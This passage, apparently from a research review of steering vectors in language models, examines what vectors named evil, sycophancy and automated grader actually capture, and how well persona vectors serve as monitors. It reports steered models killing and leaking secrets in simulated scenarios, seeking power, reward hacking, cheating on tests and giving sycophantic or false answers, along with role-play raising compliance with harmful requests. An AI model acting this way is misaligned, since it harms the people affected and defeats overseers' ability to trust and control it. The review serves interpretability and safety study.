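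Finally, Bas and Novak scored free text, while the other studies scored multiple-choice answers. Raj found that vectors chosen on multiple-choice questions carried over to free text for sycophancy but not consistently for refusal or hallucination.

So the findings are compatible. Separation relative to spread (d′) can predict how far a vector shifts multiple-choice answers even though raw separation doesn't predict how strongly free text shows a trait. It is still unknown whether d′ would predict success in free text, which someone building a cautious adviser would want to know.

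### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak also compared steering with prompting for different kinds of behaviour. A judge model scored how strongly the responses of Llama 3.1 8B showed each one, from 0 to 100:

| Category | Steered | Prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment (such as deception and sycophancy) | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes (such as pirates and athletes) | 67.1 | 88.7 |
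| Public figures (such as Marie Curie) | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can adjust a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge it needs to play a particular person. If they are right, a caution vector is more likely to work, because caution is a disposition.

The result for personality is weaker than it looks, because the steered model is compared with a prompted model, not an unsteered one, and the category includes agreeableness and conscientiousness, which chat models tend to show anyway. The ranking of the categories also depends on the coefficient. When Bas and Novak varied it, archetypes and style cues peaked highest, while personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. Public figures came last in both comparisons.

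Hallucination scored over 60 points higher with steering than with a prompt, one of the largest gains. But Raj's hallucination vector raised hallucination slightly whether he added or subtracted it, so some of this gain could come from steering making the model less accurate.

### No single direction

Braun attributes the failures to some behaviours having no single direction. For example, the model might represent caution about money and caution about medicines differently. If the training differences were (1, 0.2) for money and (−1, 0.2) for medicines, their average would be (0, 0.2), which is short and nearly at right angles to both. Such a case should produce low agreement. Tan and colleagues likewise suggest that the model may represent what people call one behaviour as several separate ones.

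If so, the remedy is to use more than one vector. *IDEEA* (2026) groups the training activations into clusters, each with its own direction, and chooses one of these directions for each input. One version uses the direction of the cluster nearest to the input's activation, and another uses the direction most closely aligned with that activation.

A behaviour may also have a usable direction at some layers but not at others. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, studied facts with one-word answers, such as which country a city is in. At each layer, he applied the model's own output step to the activation and counted how often the correct answer ranked first. He also trained a small neural network to recover the answer from the same activation. At layer 15 of Gemma 2 2B, the network recovered more than 70% of the answers in every category, while the output step recovered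 none. A flexible enough network may, however, compute part of the answer itself. Steering had almost no effect in the middle of the model but worked at later layers where the output step began to recover answers.

Across 24 concept pairs in five models, the output step's best accuracy predicted the effect of steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. Billa argues that when the small network also fails, the concept isn't present yet and no method can steer it.

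This may not apply to dispositions, which have no single correct next word. A wrong choice of layer also probably doesn't explain the failures in Tan and colleagues' datasets. When they searched all the layers again on the datasets with the worst results, the best layer hardly changed.

### A direction that the contrast missed

Alternatively, a good direction may exist that the difference in means fails to find. One result in the thesis is weak evidence for this. Even in the least steerable datasets, where the two sides overlapped along the steering vector, a linear classifier found another direction that separated them completely. But Braun trained the classifier on 1,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each and measured separation on the same activations. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can nearly always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random.

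Heyman and Vandeputte provide stronger evidence that difference in means can fail to find a much better single vector. They trained constant vectors at a single layer. At a coherence of 80, these had average trait scores of 79 in Llama 3.2 3B and 89 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 46 and 50 for difference in means. In Qwen2.5 7B the trained vector was no better, so difference in means isn't always the problem.

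A small part of a steering vector may cause most of its failures. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, looked for directions in which a slight change to the vector causes large and erratic changes in the model's next word. The part of the vector along these directions made up 1% to 5% of its squared length. When they steered with that part alone, the model favoured the unwanted response on 53% to 100% of inputs, depending on the model, task and layer. Removing that part improved free text in all 25 conditions they tested. They built each vector from only 20 pairs, so some of what they removed could be noise that a larger sample would have averaged out. Their failure rate isn't comparable with that of Tan and colleagues, because it counts every input on which the unwanted word is more likely than the wanted one, even if steering has narrowed the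 gap.

In one comparison in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), the best vector for six of the seven datasets came from another behaviour's dataset. The best vector for short-sighted choices came from a corrigibility dataset, and its cosine similarity with the short-sightedness vector was −0.09. When many vectors are compared, one from another dataset will sometimes do best by luck, but a nearly unrelated vector shouldn't outperform a behaviour's own vector if that vector captures the behaviour well. Steering at ordinary strengths had little effect on about a quarter of the prompts. A coefficient of 8 affected almost all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off topic.

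### Knowledge that a vector can't add

Bas and Novak explain the results for public figures by arguing that a vector can't add facts such as Marie Curie's discovery of radium. But the same model scored 89.1 when a prompt asked it to play these people, so it already has most of the knowledge it needs. The vector seems to lack a way to bring up the right fact at the right moment. When the name "Marie Curie" is in the prompt, attention heads can attend to it whenever it is relevant. A question about her childhood and one about her laboratory call for different facts, and differences like these largely cancel when the researcher averages over questions to compute the vector.

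This explanation doesn't account for anti-steerable inputs, because answering "Yes" or "No" to a statement about one's own goals takes no special knowledge. It probably explains little about caution either. The model needs to know that two medicines interact, but the user's question names them, and the model can attend to those names with or without a system prompt.

That leaves the other two explanations for most of the relevant failures, and low agreement fits both. A more direct test would be to train one constant vector on prompted replies about money and try it on questions about medicines and databases. If it makes the model careful about all three, a shared direction exists and the original contrast missed it. If each topic needs its own vector, there may be no single direction for caution. Even a vector that passed could work through a different mechanism than the prompt, since Hewitt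 trained one vector to steer four different tasks.

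## Whether the vector carries over beyond the prompts that produced it

If part of the caution vector comes from a quirk of its prompts, such as the word "adviser", that part should be of little use without those prompts. Researchers therefore test vectors in settings unlike the ones that produced them: models that acquired a trait through training, earlier or later versions of a model, other formats and other personas. A vector that still works in these settings probably reflects more than the wording of its prompts.

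A vector that carries over beyond its original prompts may still not capture caution. Suppose a developer trains the chatbot on thousands of letters from careful financial advisers. Its advice becomes both more cautious and more hedged, so the change would show up about as well on a vector that mostly captures hedging as on one that captures caution. Transfer is therefore good evidence against narrow confounds, such as a particular phrase, but much weaker evidence against broad ones, such as tone.

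### From prompts to training

Chen and colleagues (2025) reported the best-known positive result in Anthropic's persona-vector study. They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on small datasets. Some datasets contained explicit examples of evil, sycophancy or hallucination. Others contained only mistakes, such as bad medical advice, insecure code or wrong solutions to math problems, and had correct versions for comparison. Training on the wrong math solutions was enough to make a model more evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucinate.

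For each fine-tuned model, they averaged the activations at the last token of the test prompts, before any reply. They then subtracted the original model's average and measured the difference along the persona vector:

shift = (h̄ after training − h̄ before training)·v / ‖v‖

The correlation between the shift and a judge's score for the trait ranged from 0.76 to 0.97 across models and traits. None of the test prompts asked for the trait, so the wording of the original system prompts can't explain the correlation. The tone of the reply can't directly explain it either, because the shift was measured before the model wrote anything.

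Vectors for the wrong trait also did fairly well, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. This range overlaps with the range for the right vectors, probably because a dataset that raises one of these traits often raises the others. Much of the correlation could therefore come from something general, such as how badly the data damaged the model's character. Only the right vector's advantage over the wrong ones is evidence about a particular trait.

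The shifts along a vector can correlate perfectly with caution even if the vector also contains style. In the two-axis example, v = (2, 1.5) mixes the two. If three datasets raise caution by 1, 2 and 3 and leave style unchanged, the shifts along v are 0.8, 1.6 and 2.4, which correlate perfectly with caution. If each dataset also raises style in proportion to caution, the shifts along a vector containing only style correlate perfectly with caution too.

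Anthropic also subtracted the vectors from the fine-tuned models, which reversed the unwanted changes but somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Adding the vectors during training largely prevented the changes. So the changes seem to depend partly on these directions. But a judge might also give a lower score for evil if the intervention only removed a menacing tone.

Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to choose training data from a large collection of real conversations. They compared each reply with the model's own reply to the same message and measured the difference along the vector. Models trained on the conversations with the largest differences generally showed more of the trait than models trained on a random sample, and models trained on those with the smallest differences generally showed less. This held even after a language model had filtered out conversations that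 openly showed the trait. The vector evidently measured something less obvious that still taught the trait, or at least whatever the judge scored as the trait.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026) offers a reason for these results. Fine-tuning can in effect add a constant vector to the residual stream, and if that vector lies along a persona direction, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. In the paper's example, a model trained only to delete files also gives malicious answers to general questions, because moving along an existing "evil" direction is easier than learning the narrow task alone. This would explain why a vector taken from prompts predicts the effects of training. Moving along the direction would also strengthen any incidental features that the model stores there.

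Some evidence of this kind is weaker than it looks. *Personality Vector* (2025) compares activations from a model prompted to have a personality and a model fine-tuned to have it, and finds cosine similarities above 0.90 while both answer a personality questionnaire. But whole activations share much that is unrelated to personality. In the two-axis example, the cautious and reckless activations, (7, 1.75) and (5, 0.25), have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

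### Predicting behaviour under new prompts

Anthropic also tested the vectors as monitors, using system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it. Activations along the vector just before the reply correlated with the reply's trait score at 0.75 to 0.83. Most of this correlation came from differences between kinds of prompt, and the correlations were more modest among prompts of the same kind. A caution vector that performed like this would help a developer detect that someone had told the chatbot to be reckless. It would be less help in finding a single careless reply from a chatbot with ordinary instructions, which is what the developer would usually want to catch.

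### Vectors from early in training

Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors could carry over despite a larger difference between the original prompts and the new setting. They took vectors from 17 checkpoints, or saved versions, of OLMo 3 7B during its pretraining, when it was learning to predict text and hadn't yet become a chatbot. Such a model doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". Even the earliest vectors steered the finished chat model as it answered users in the ordinary way.

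Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The weights, the format and the grammatical person all changed between that point and the chat model, so wording is unlikely to explain the vectors' effect. Moskvoretskii and colleagues also ran controls with random and shuffled vectors.

The effect of the evil vector levelled off after about 12 billion tokens of training, while humour had barely emerged by the end. In a second model, Apertus 8B, evil vectors taken before 13 trillion of the roughly 15 trillion pretraining tokens had almost no effect on the chat version. In OLMo, the vectors for evil and impoliteness changed in parallel during pretraining, and Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that the two may be intertwined. Some of what transfers as evil could therefore be rudeness.

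They also extracted evil vectors from dialogues, stories and descriptions of Alex. Without steering, the model scored between 1 and 2 out of 100 for evil. The table shows how many points each vector added.

| Source of the vector | Tested on descriptions | Tested on dialogues | Tested on stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 11.2 | 21.5 | 6.7 |
| Dialogues | 8.8 | 18.8 | 3.7 |
| Stories | 7.7 | 25.5 | 5.8 |

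All the gains were statistically significant except the one from using the dialogue vector on stories. Vectors did not consistently work better on the format they came from, and the story vector worked better on dialogues than the dialogue vector did. Yet the cosines between the three vectors were all below 0.5. If each vector is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part of its own, in the same proportions for all three, then the common part accounts for less than half of each vector's squared length.

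The vectors also produced different kinds of evil characters. The description vector produced more who lash out when their pride is hurt, while the dialogue vector produced more who justify harm by their ideals and very few who enjoy it. Similarly, two vectors for caution might both make the adviser more cautious, one through worry about losing money and the other through worry about being blamed.

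### The default assistant in three models

Researchers can't directly compare vectors from different models, because each model has its own activation space. Lu and colleagues instead compared how the same roles were arranged in each model. In each of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, they found the direction along which the role vectors varied most, then measured each role vector's cosine similarity with it. These similarities correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, near the default assistant, and bards and ghosts were at the other. The correlations were lower for the second direction (0.89 between Qwen and Llama, and below 0.61 for pairs with Gemma) and lower still for the third.

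The Assistant Axis, the default assistant's average activation minus the average over the roles, points roughly the same way as this main direction. It also affects models never trained as assistants. When Lu and colleagues added the axis from a chat model to the corresponding pretrained model and had it continue "My job is to", the model more often described supportive and professional work, such as therapy and consulting, and less often described religious work.

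So the direction isn't specific to one model or to the chat format. But a direction for plain prose would also line up across models, because consultants write more plainly than bards in any model. Style seems to be part of the axis, since steering Llama and Gemma far enough away from the assistant made them write mystical, poetic prose.

The axis also predicts some behaviour, though not very specifically. Lu and colleagues had Qwen play a role in one turn and then sent a harmful request in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant's end of the axis, the more often the model complied, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. But the angel and the demon were about equally far from the assistant, so a developer who used the axis to detect harmful intentions would treat them alike, even though the demon complied more.

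### How a character talks

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, compared trait vectors with millions of volunteers' ratings of fictional characters. To get the vectors, they had Qwen2.5 7B play characters from the two ends of a trait scale, with prompts such as "You are Petyr Baelish from Game of Thrones, known for being cunning". Vectors for the same trait from different pairs of characters had a median correlation of 0.595, compared with 0.003 for different traits. Each vector therefore depends a good deal on the characters used but still reflects the trait. Some of the agreement must come from the trait words and scenarios, though, which were the same for every pair.

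A harder test used quotations from 256 characters that had not been used to build the vectors. Geng and colleagues ran each character's lines through the model, measured the activations along all 385 trait vectors, and compared this profile with the volunteers' ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and 95% of the characters had a positive correlation. The quotations contained almost no trait words, so the model could not have produced these correlations by matching words in the prompts.

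Geng and colleagues found that when the profiles were wrong, the vectors reflected how the character talks. Little John's blunt lines made him look cold and selfish, though volunteers rate him as warm. Denny Crane, a lawyer in decline who speaks with great confidence, came out as focused and precise, but volunteers see him as absent-minded.

This is a clear case of tone transferring, but it isn't quite a fair test of the vectors. Geng and colleagues identified the cause after seeing which characters failed, and the model was given only the dialogue. A person who had read only Little John's lines might well think him cold too. It would be more informative to choose in advance characters whose manner and decisions conflict, and to include the decisions in the text.

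### Instructions and examples

The most detailed evidence against a common representation comes from simpler tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A prompt can specify such a task with an instruction or a few worked examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, asked whether both methods produce the same internal representation.

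They used function vectors, which come from individual attention heads instead of the whole residual stream. To find the relevant heads, they took a prompt that didn't specify the task and replaced one head's output with its average output on prompts that did. They ranked heads by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the top 20 heads.

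Vectors from instructions and from examples both worked. In the best models, adding the instruction vector raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% when the prompt contained no instruction. But the two methods picked mostly different heads. Their top 20 shared only 7 heads in the Llama 3.2 3B models and 4 in the Llama 3.1 8B models.

Several controls support the finding:

- An uninformative prompt is easy to make from examples, by shuffling the answers. For instructions there is no obvious equivalent, so Davidson and colleagues tried three: random tokens that the model finds equally probable, ordinary prose, and instructions for other tasks. The top heads differed little between them.
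- They built vectors from the heads found with one method and the activations recorded with the other. These worked less well than matched vectors. Using instruction heads with activations from examples generally did less damage than the reverse.
- Vectors built from unrelated heads left accuracy at the unsteered level or lower, so the mixed vectors weren't working merely because any 20 heads would do.

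Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they carry different information. However, in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from steering more strongly.

An overlap of 4 in 20 is also weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than it seems. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads, so two random sets of 20 would share 0.4 on average, a tenth of the actual overlap. The effect of instructions was weaker and spread over more heads, which makes it less clear which ones belong in the top 20. Davidson and colleagues describe the mechanisms as partly overlapping and acknowledge they can't prove that no common representation exists.

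In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found what may be such a representation. They studied seven relations between words, such as opposites, using prompts in three formats: open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and multiple choice. For the same relation, function vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts. They then built "concept vectors" from a different set of heads, chosen because their outputs were similar for prompts with the same relation, whatever the format.

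In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to complete a prompt that mixed opposites with translations into French and ended with the word "salty". The function vector for opposites from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts mainly raised the probability of the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. The concept vectors from the same three formats raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points, respectively. Across the experiments, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, while concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed.

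So a developer who picks the vector that steers best on prompts like the original ones may be selecting for format. The evil vectors from dialogues and stories seemed to avoid this problem, but a judge scoring evil might miss format features that those vectors also carried, which would be much harder to notice than an opening bracket where a word should be. The tasks that produced such brackets were also short and had one right answer, and dispositions may not depend on attention heads in the same way.

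### Under another persona

A monitor built on the default assistant also has to work when a user has persuaded the model to adopt another persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports extracting trait vectors again while the model played other personas. The vector for a trait such as assertiveness changed substantially with the persona. These changes were accompanied by differences in the vectors' steering effects and in how well probes detected the trait. The paper warns that monitors may get worse as a model moves away from its default character, which is when developers most need them.

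Different vectors can still have something in common, as the three evil vectors did. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that some directions carry over. They had Gemma 3 27B, in its default persona, repeatedly choose between two tasks. They estimated from the choices how much it favoured each task, and trained a linear probe to predict these estimates from the activations.

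They then applied the same probe while the model played other personas, including an evil one whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with the default assistant's. If the probe had learned only the default assistant's preferences, its predictions for the evil persona should have had a slightly negative correlation with that persona's own preferences. The correlation was instead weakly positive, at +0.24. A probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text rated benign tasks above harmful ones under both personas, whereas Gemma's probe reversed its ranking under the evil one. The topic of the tasks therefore doesn't seem to explain the result.

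Steering carried over more strongly. Adding the probe's direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other moved the chance of choosing the first task from about 5% to about 95%, averaged over six personas. In open-ended conversation, the same direction made the evil persona more evil but had no measurable effect on how evil the default assistant was. Testing it only on the evil persona might therefore have led someone to mistake it for a vector for evil.

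Gilg and colleagues fitted their direction to choices rather than taking a difference in means between prompts. Their result shows that different personas can share a direction, but a difference in means might not recover it.

### Which transfers separate caution from tone

The evil persona was a useful test because the two explanations predicted opposite results. In most of the other transfer tests, they don't. Successful transfer to another checkpoint, format or language shows that a vector doesn't depend on quirks of the original one. But if cautious replies are hedged in every setting, a vector that captures only hedging would also transfer.

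Fine-tuning can separate the two if the researcher chooses the data to do so. She could train three copies of the model, one on cautious and hedged advice, one on cautious and blunt advice, and one on reckless and hedged advice. The table shows the shift each vector would register in the two-axis example if each dataset moved caution by 1 and style by 0.75, up or down.

| Training data | Pure caution vector | Mixed vector (2, 1.5) | Pure style vector |
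|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and hedged | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Cautious and blunt | 1 | 0.35 | −0.75 |
| Reckless and hedged | −1 | −0.35 | 0.75 |

The first dataset doesn't distinguish the vectors, and the mixed vector even gives the largest reading there. The style vector gives the wrong sign on both of the other datasets. The mixed vector gives the right signs, but its reading falls from 1.25 to 0.35 when the advice is blunt, even though the model is just as cautious.

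A vector that fails such a test is a poor measure of caution, but the model may still contain a better one. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts produced a bracket instead of "sweet", but other attention heads in the same model represented the relation well enough on the same prompts to produce the right word.

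## What three named vectors turned out to contain

Researchers usually name a vector after the contrast they intended its prompts to express. In 2026, researchers examined three vectors named "evil", "automated grader" and "sycophancy". They compared what each vector resembles with what it does to the model, and the two often differed.

### Evil and dread

One group built an evil vector for Qwen2.5 7B by following Anthropic's persona-vector recipe exactly, with the same prompts and judge model. The vector passed the usual checks. When they added it to the model, the judge rated the model's replies 92.89 out of 100 for evil on average. When they ran those replies through the unsteered model, its activations lay much further along the vector than they did for normal replies.

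They then tried to find out what the vector meant to the model. Questioning the steered model directly produced somewhat incoherent answers, so they taught the unsteered model a new word for the behaviour and questioned it about the word. The method, called neologism learning, comes from Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. It works like this:

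1. The researcher adds a made-up word to the vocabulary as a new token.
2. She trains only that token's embedding, which is the list of numbers the lookup table gives for it. The rest of the model stays frozen. Here the training data were pairs of evil and normal replies, and the training taught the model to give the evil kind when a prompt contained the new word.
3. She asks the model what the word means, in many different ways, and has another model summarise the answers.

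Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues asked the model open-ended questions, such as what kinds of responses the word describes, because a single synonym can't convey much. Some questions produced nothing useful. But when they trained a word on incorrect answers, the model's description of the word mentioned incorrect answers, so the method can work when the researcher already knows what the word should mean.

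With the evil vector, the result depended on the training data. A word trained on replies to evil system prompts came to mean evil. A word trained on replies written under steering was summarized as something like masochistic existential dread, with evil as a minor part. Steering with two other persona vectors also produced meanings that didn't match the vectors' names. The word for sycophancy came to mean mainly warmth, with synonyms such as "smitten" and "head-over-heels", and the word for hallucination came to mean mysticism.

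A model could describe its own word incorrectly, or use ordinary words in an unusual sense. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* reports that an early experiment found "lack" to be a "machine-only synonym", a word that works as a synonym for the model but not for people. The researchers therefore tested "dread" separately. They prompted the unsteered model to be dreadful but not evil, and measured its replies along the evil vector. The prompted replies measured about as high as the steered replies, but the judge gave the prompted replies an evil score of only 18.71.

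They concluded that the evil vector is better explained as a dread vector, which leads to evil when the model expresses the dread freely. The readings support only part of this. Suppose the two axes of the earlier example stand for evil and dread, and the vector is again (2, 1.5). A reply with three units of evil and no dread has a reading of 2.4 along the vector, and so does a reply with four units of dread and no evil. A high reading therefore doesn't show that a reply is evil.

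The vector's effect is a separate matter, because it depends on how later layers respond to each part of the vector. The evil part could produce the entire effect when the vector is added, and the readings would be exactly the same. The score of 92.89 is much more direct evidence about the effect, and it suggests that the name "evil" fairly describes what steering does.

The word trained on steered replies produced evil replies itself, with an average evil score of 80.21. These replies were more coherent than the steered ones, and their readings along the vector were more than two standard deviations higher. The word was trained on very evil replies, so it probably learned evil along with dread, and the model may have left most of the evil out when it described the word. The result therefore doesn't establish that dread alone can bring out evil. A more informative test would be to build a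 vector from the replies that are full of dread but not evil, add it to the model, and see whether the evil score rises.

(The steered replies alone don't explain why the word worked so well. A new steering vector built from them had about the same effect on evil as the original, made the text much less coherent, and didn't reproduce the higher readings.)

The comparison was also uneven because the dread replies came from one detailed prompt, while the evil replies used to derive the vector came from five fairly plain ones. A detailed prompt may produce more extreme and more uniform replies, which would be easier to separate from normal text whatever their subject. When the researchers wrote one detailed prompt for replies that expressed evil without dread, the vector separated those replies from normal text only slightly less clearly than it separated the dread replies. This result fits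 a vector that mixes evil and dread better than one that represents only dread.

"Dread" may not be the right word for the other ingredient either. When asked how to become powerful, the model playing a dreadful but not evil character called the pursuit of power "a grim mirage, an ephemeral phantom". This reply is melodramatic as well as gloomy, and a chat model playing a villain is probably melodramatic too. Measuring the vector on evil replies written in plain prose would show whether it partly captures this theatrical style.

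The results for the other two vectors are weaker. A prompt to be warm but not sycophantic gave high readings along the sycophancy vector, but the replies still scored 55.37 for sycophancy, compared with 89.13 for steered replies, so many of them must still have been sycophantic. For hallucination, the mystical replies scored nearly as high as the steered ones, partly because the judge counted a reply as hallucination even when the model wrote that Kennedy never met aliens before imagining that he had.

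### Who grades and what the grader rewards

The "automated grader" vector has almost the opposite problem, because it causes behaviour that it doesn't resemble. The post *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* describes building the vector for Qwen3.6 27B from 270 contrast pairs. Both versions in a pair contained the same task, such as a simple coding problem, but one included a note that a script would check the answer, and the other a note that a person would evaluate it. The vector is the average difference between the two versions' activations at layer 36, at the last token before the model begins to write. Steering adds this vector at every token.

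None of the prompts mentioned violence or dishonesty, but steering towards the automated grader made the model more likely to cause a man's death in one simulated scenario and to leak company secrets in another. Steering towards the human grader made both less likely. In text adventure games, the model steered towards the automated grader sought more power and killed more often. It also did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and sometimes chose answers it had already identified as false. In one case, it reasoned that the question looked like trivia and that misconceptions are often the expected answers on trivia tests.

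In other tests, the effect was reversed or absent. Steering towards the automated grader made the model deceive and manipulate less in the text adventures and behave slightly better in a blackmail scenario. Steering towards the human grader increased sycophancy and, unexpectedly, cheating on a set of impossible coding tasks. Refusals of harmful requests showed no clear change.

The authors interpret the results through *RL creates split personas*, an August 2026 post arguing that reinforcement learning trains a model to adopt the persona most likely to be rewarded in each context. On this view, a prompt about a checking script evokes a persona that games the test, and the vector induces that persona in other situations. They also consider a simpler explanation, that the vector changes what the model expects the grader to reward. This would explain terse answers and some cheating, but they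 find it hard to see why an automatic grader would reward killing someone.

They also used a tool called J-Lens to turn the vector into a list of tokens. The tokens on the automated side were computer vocabulary and code formatting, and those on the human side included words such as "thoughtful" and "warmly". Claude Fable 5.1 predicted the effects of steering no better from this list than from a description of the prompts. With either one, it judged the drop in deception and the blackmail result very surprising.

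A commenter pointed out that the prompts differ in two ways. The script checks whether the answer is correct, while the person rates how good it is. The pairs therefore vary both the evaluator and the criterion, and the vector could reflect either. To separate them, the commenter wrote prompts for all four combinations and applied them to 48 tasks:

| | Marks the answer correct or incorrect | Rates overall quality |
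|---|---|---|
| Machine evaluator | MC | MQ |
| Human evaluator | HC | HQ |

If these letters also stand for the average activations, the evaluator direction is the average difference between machine and human, and the criterion direction is the average difference between correctness and quality:

E = ½[(MC − HC) + (MQ − HQ)]

C = ½[(MC − MQ) + (HC − HQ)]

When they are added, MQ and HC each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

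E + C = ½(2MC − 2HQ) = MC − HQ

This is the contrast in the original pairs, between a machine checking for correctness and a human rating quality. The commenter's version of MC − HQ had a cosine of 0.863 with the original vector. The commenter used fewer tasks and different wordings, which partly explains why the cosine wasn't higher.

The original vector was named after the grader's identity, but it resembles the grading rule at least as closely. Its cosine was 0.661 with the evaluator direction and 0.757 with the criterion direction. It also had a cosine of 0.535 with a contrast between a program and a person who only store the answer, so part of it is probably a general distinction between machines and people. It had a cosine of 0.342 with a contrast between terse, mechanical writing and warm, conversational writing.

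The cosine with a contrast between a ruthless optimiser and an ethical assistant was only 0.018. Someone who judged the vector by what it resembles would have expected it to be harmless. (A different pair of prompts for ruthlessness might have given a higher cosine, since vectors for the same trait can differ a lot.)

The commenter then removed the part each direction shared with the other and steered with what was left. The table shows the change in each score between steering towards the human side and steering equally strongly towards the automated side. The first number in each cell is for strengths of −0.1 and +0.1, and the second is for −0.3 and +0.3. The reward-hacking gap measures how far the model pursues the stated grading rule at the expense of a good answer.

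| Vector | Killing, percentage points | Leaking, percentage points | Reward-hacking gap | TruthfulQA, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 / 70 | 16 / 58 | 10 / 27 | −4.7 / −8.5 |
| Evaluator only | 0 / 42 | 0 / 8 | 11 / 22 | −3.2 / −4.4 |
| Criterion only | 22 / 70 | 42 / 54 | −3 / 5 | −0.6 / −3.8 |
| Random | 6 / −18 | −16 / −46 | −1 / −3 | 1.0 / 0.4 |

The commenter concludes that violence and leaking follow the criterion, while reward hacking, truthfulness and personality follow the evaluator. The table supports this well for reward hacking, but for truthfulness only at the lower strength, since the two directions had similar effects at 0.3.

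The results for killing and leaking are harder to judge because of the random vector, which was as long as the original. At a strength of 0.3, it moved the leaking rate by 46 points, from 94% in one direction to 48% in the other. Many random vectors of that length might do something similar, so the original vector's 58-point effect can't all be attributed to what it contains. At 0.1, the random vector had less effect, the evaluator direction changed neither rate, and the criterion direction raised both. But all the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests about 50 runs per condition, and with that many runs chance alone would produce differences of around 9 points. The criterion direction's effect on leaking is well outside that range and its effect on killing probably is too, though one random vector gives little idea of how much the effects of such vectors vary.

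At +0.3, the evaluator direction raised the personality scores for power-seeking from 19 to 42 and for Machiavellianism from 34 to 44, while the criterion direction lowered them to 13 and 27. The original vector, which combines the two directions, raised power-seeking to 33 and left Machiavellianism at 34, probably because the two directions' effects on Machiavellianism cancelled out. A researcher who tested only the original vector at this strength would conclude that it had nothing to do with Machiavellianism.

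For reward hacking and TruthfulQA, the separate effects add up to roughly the original's effect. At 0.3, for example, 22 and 5 make 27. This was not guaranteed. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for one task, but their sum steered for a completely unrelated one. So even though the directions sum algebraically to the original vector, steering is needed to test whether their effects add up to its effect.

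The commenter called the work a bit rushed, and one reported number is inconsistent with the others. After the separation, the criterion direction has a reported cosine of 0.46 with the original vector, but the other reported values imply about 0.57. This discrepancy affects the account of the vector's geometry more than the steering results.

### A baseline with no grader

The difference between two prompts also can't show which prompt causes an effect. The vector might have made the model more violent by moving it towards an automated grader or away from a human one. The post describes an attempt to settle this with a third set of prompts, which contained the tasks but no statement about grading.

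Let N be the average activation with no statement, H the average with the human grader, and A the average with the automated one. The original vector is A − H. Two more vectors were built, N − H and N − A. N − H should contain the effect of the human grader alone. Subtracting N − A from N − H gives back A − H.

In the simulated scenarios, steering the model towards the human grader made it behave better with either vector. Steering it away from the human grader made it behave worse with A − H but not with N − H, and the authors conclude that the harm comes mostly from the automated grader. The results were less clear in the text adventures. Steering away from the human grader with N − H didn't cause the rise in killing and power-seeking seen with A − H, but steering towards the human grader with N − H didn't reduce them, whereas A − H had.

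This is not a clean test, because N − H and N − A have similar lengths and a cosine of about 0.8. Most of what they contain is therefore common to both, perhaps the presence of any statement about grading. If the lengths are equal, the cosine between N − H and A − H is only about 0.32, so adding N − H mostly removes the idea of being graded and moves the model only a little away from human graders in particular. The commenter's problem also remains, because the human statement still includes a rating of quality. Steering with A − N would test the automated grader more directly, and repeating this for each criterion would show whether the grader or the grading rule matters.

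The researchers also changed the prompts without steering, making tasks look more or less like automatically graded ones. Their preliminary results went in the same direction as the steering results, and they are more direct evidence on whether the vector captures what the prompt evokes.

### Doubt and sycophancy

Two vectors can also have nearly the same effect while barely resembling each other. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Alam and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophancy vector with vectors for roles from Lu and colleagues' collection. They built the sycophancy vector in the usual way, from about 2,000 pairs of multiple-choice answers, one agreeing with the user and the other disagreeing. Each role vector is the average activation in that role minus the average for the default assistant. Three of the roles involve doubt or scrutiny: the skeptic, the devil's advocate and the judge.

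The test used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. Every question appeared with the answers in both orders because Gemma 2 27B chose option A 93% of the time. Kelkar and colleagues measured the log probability of the matching answer minus the log probability of the other. They chose the steering coefficients using half of the questions and tested them on the rest. The table shows the change in this margin and the percentage-point change in how often the model agreed with the user.

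| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, margin | Gemma 2 27B, agreement | Qwen 3 32B, margin | Qwen 3 32B, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, subtracted | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
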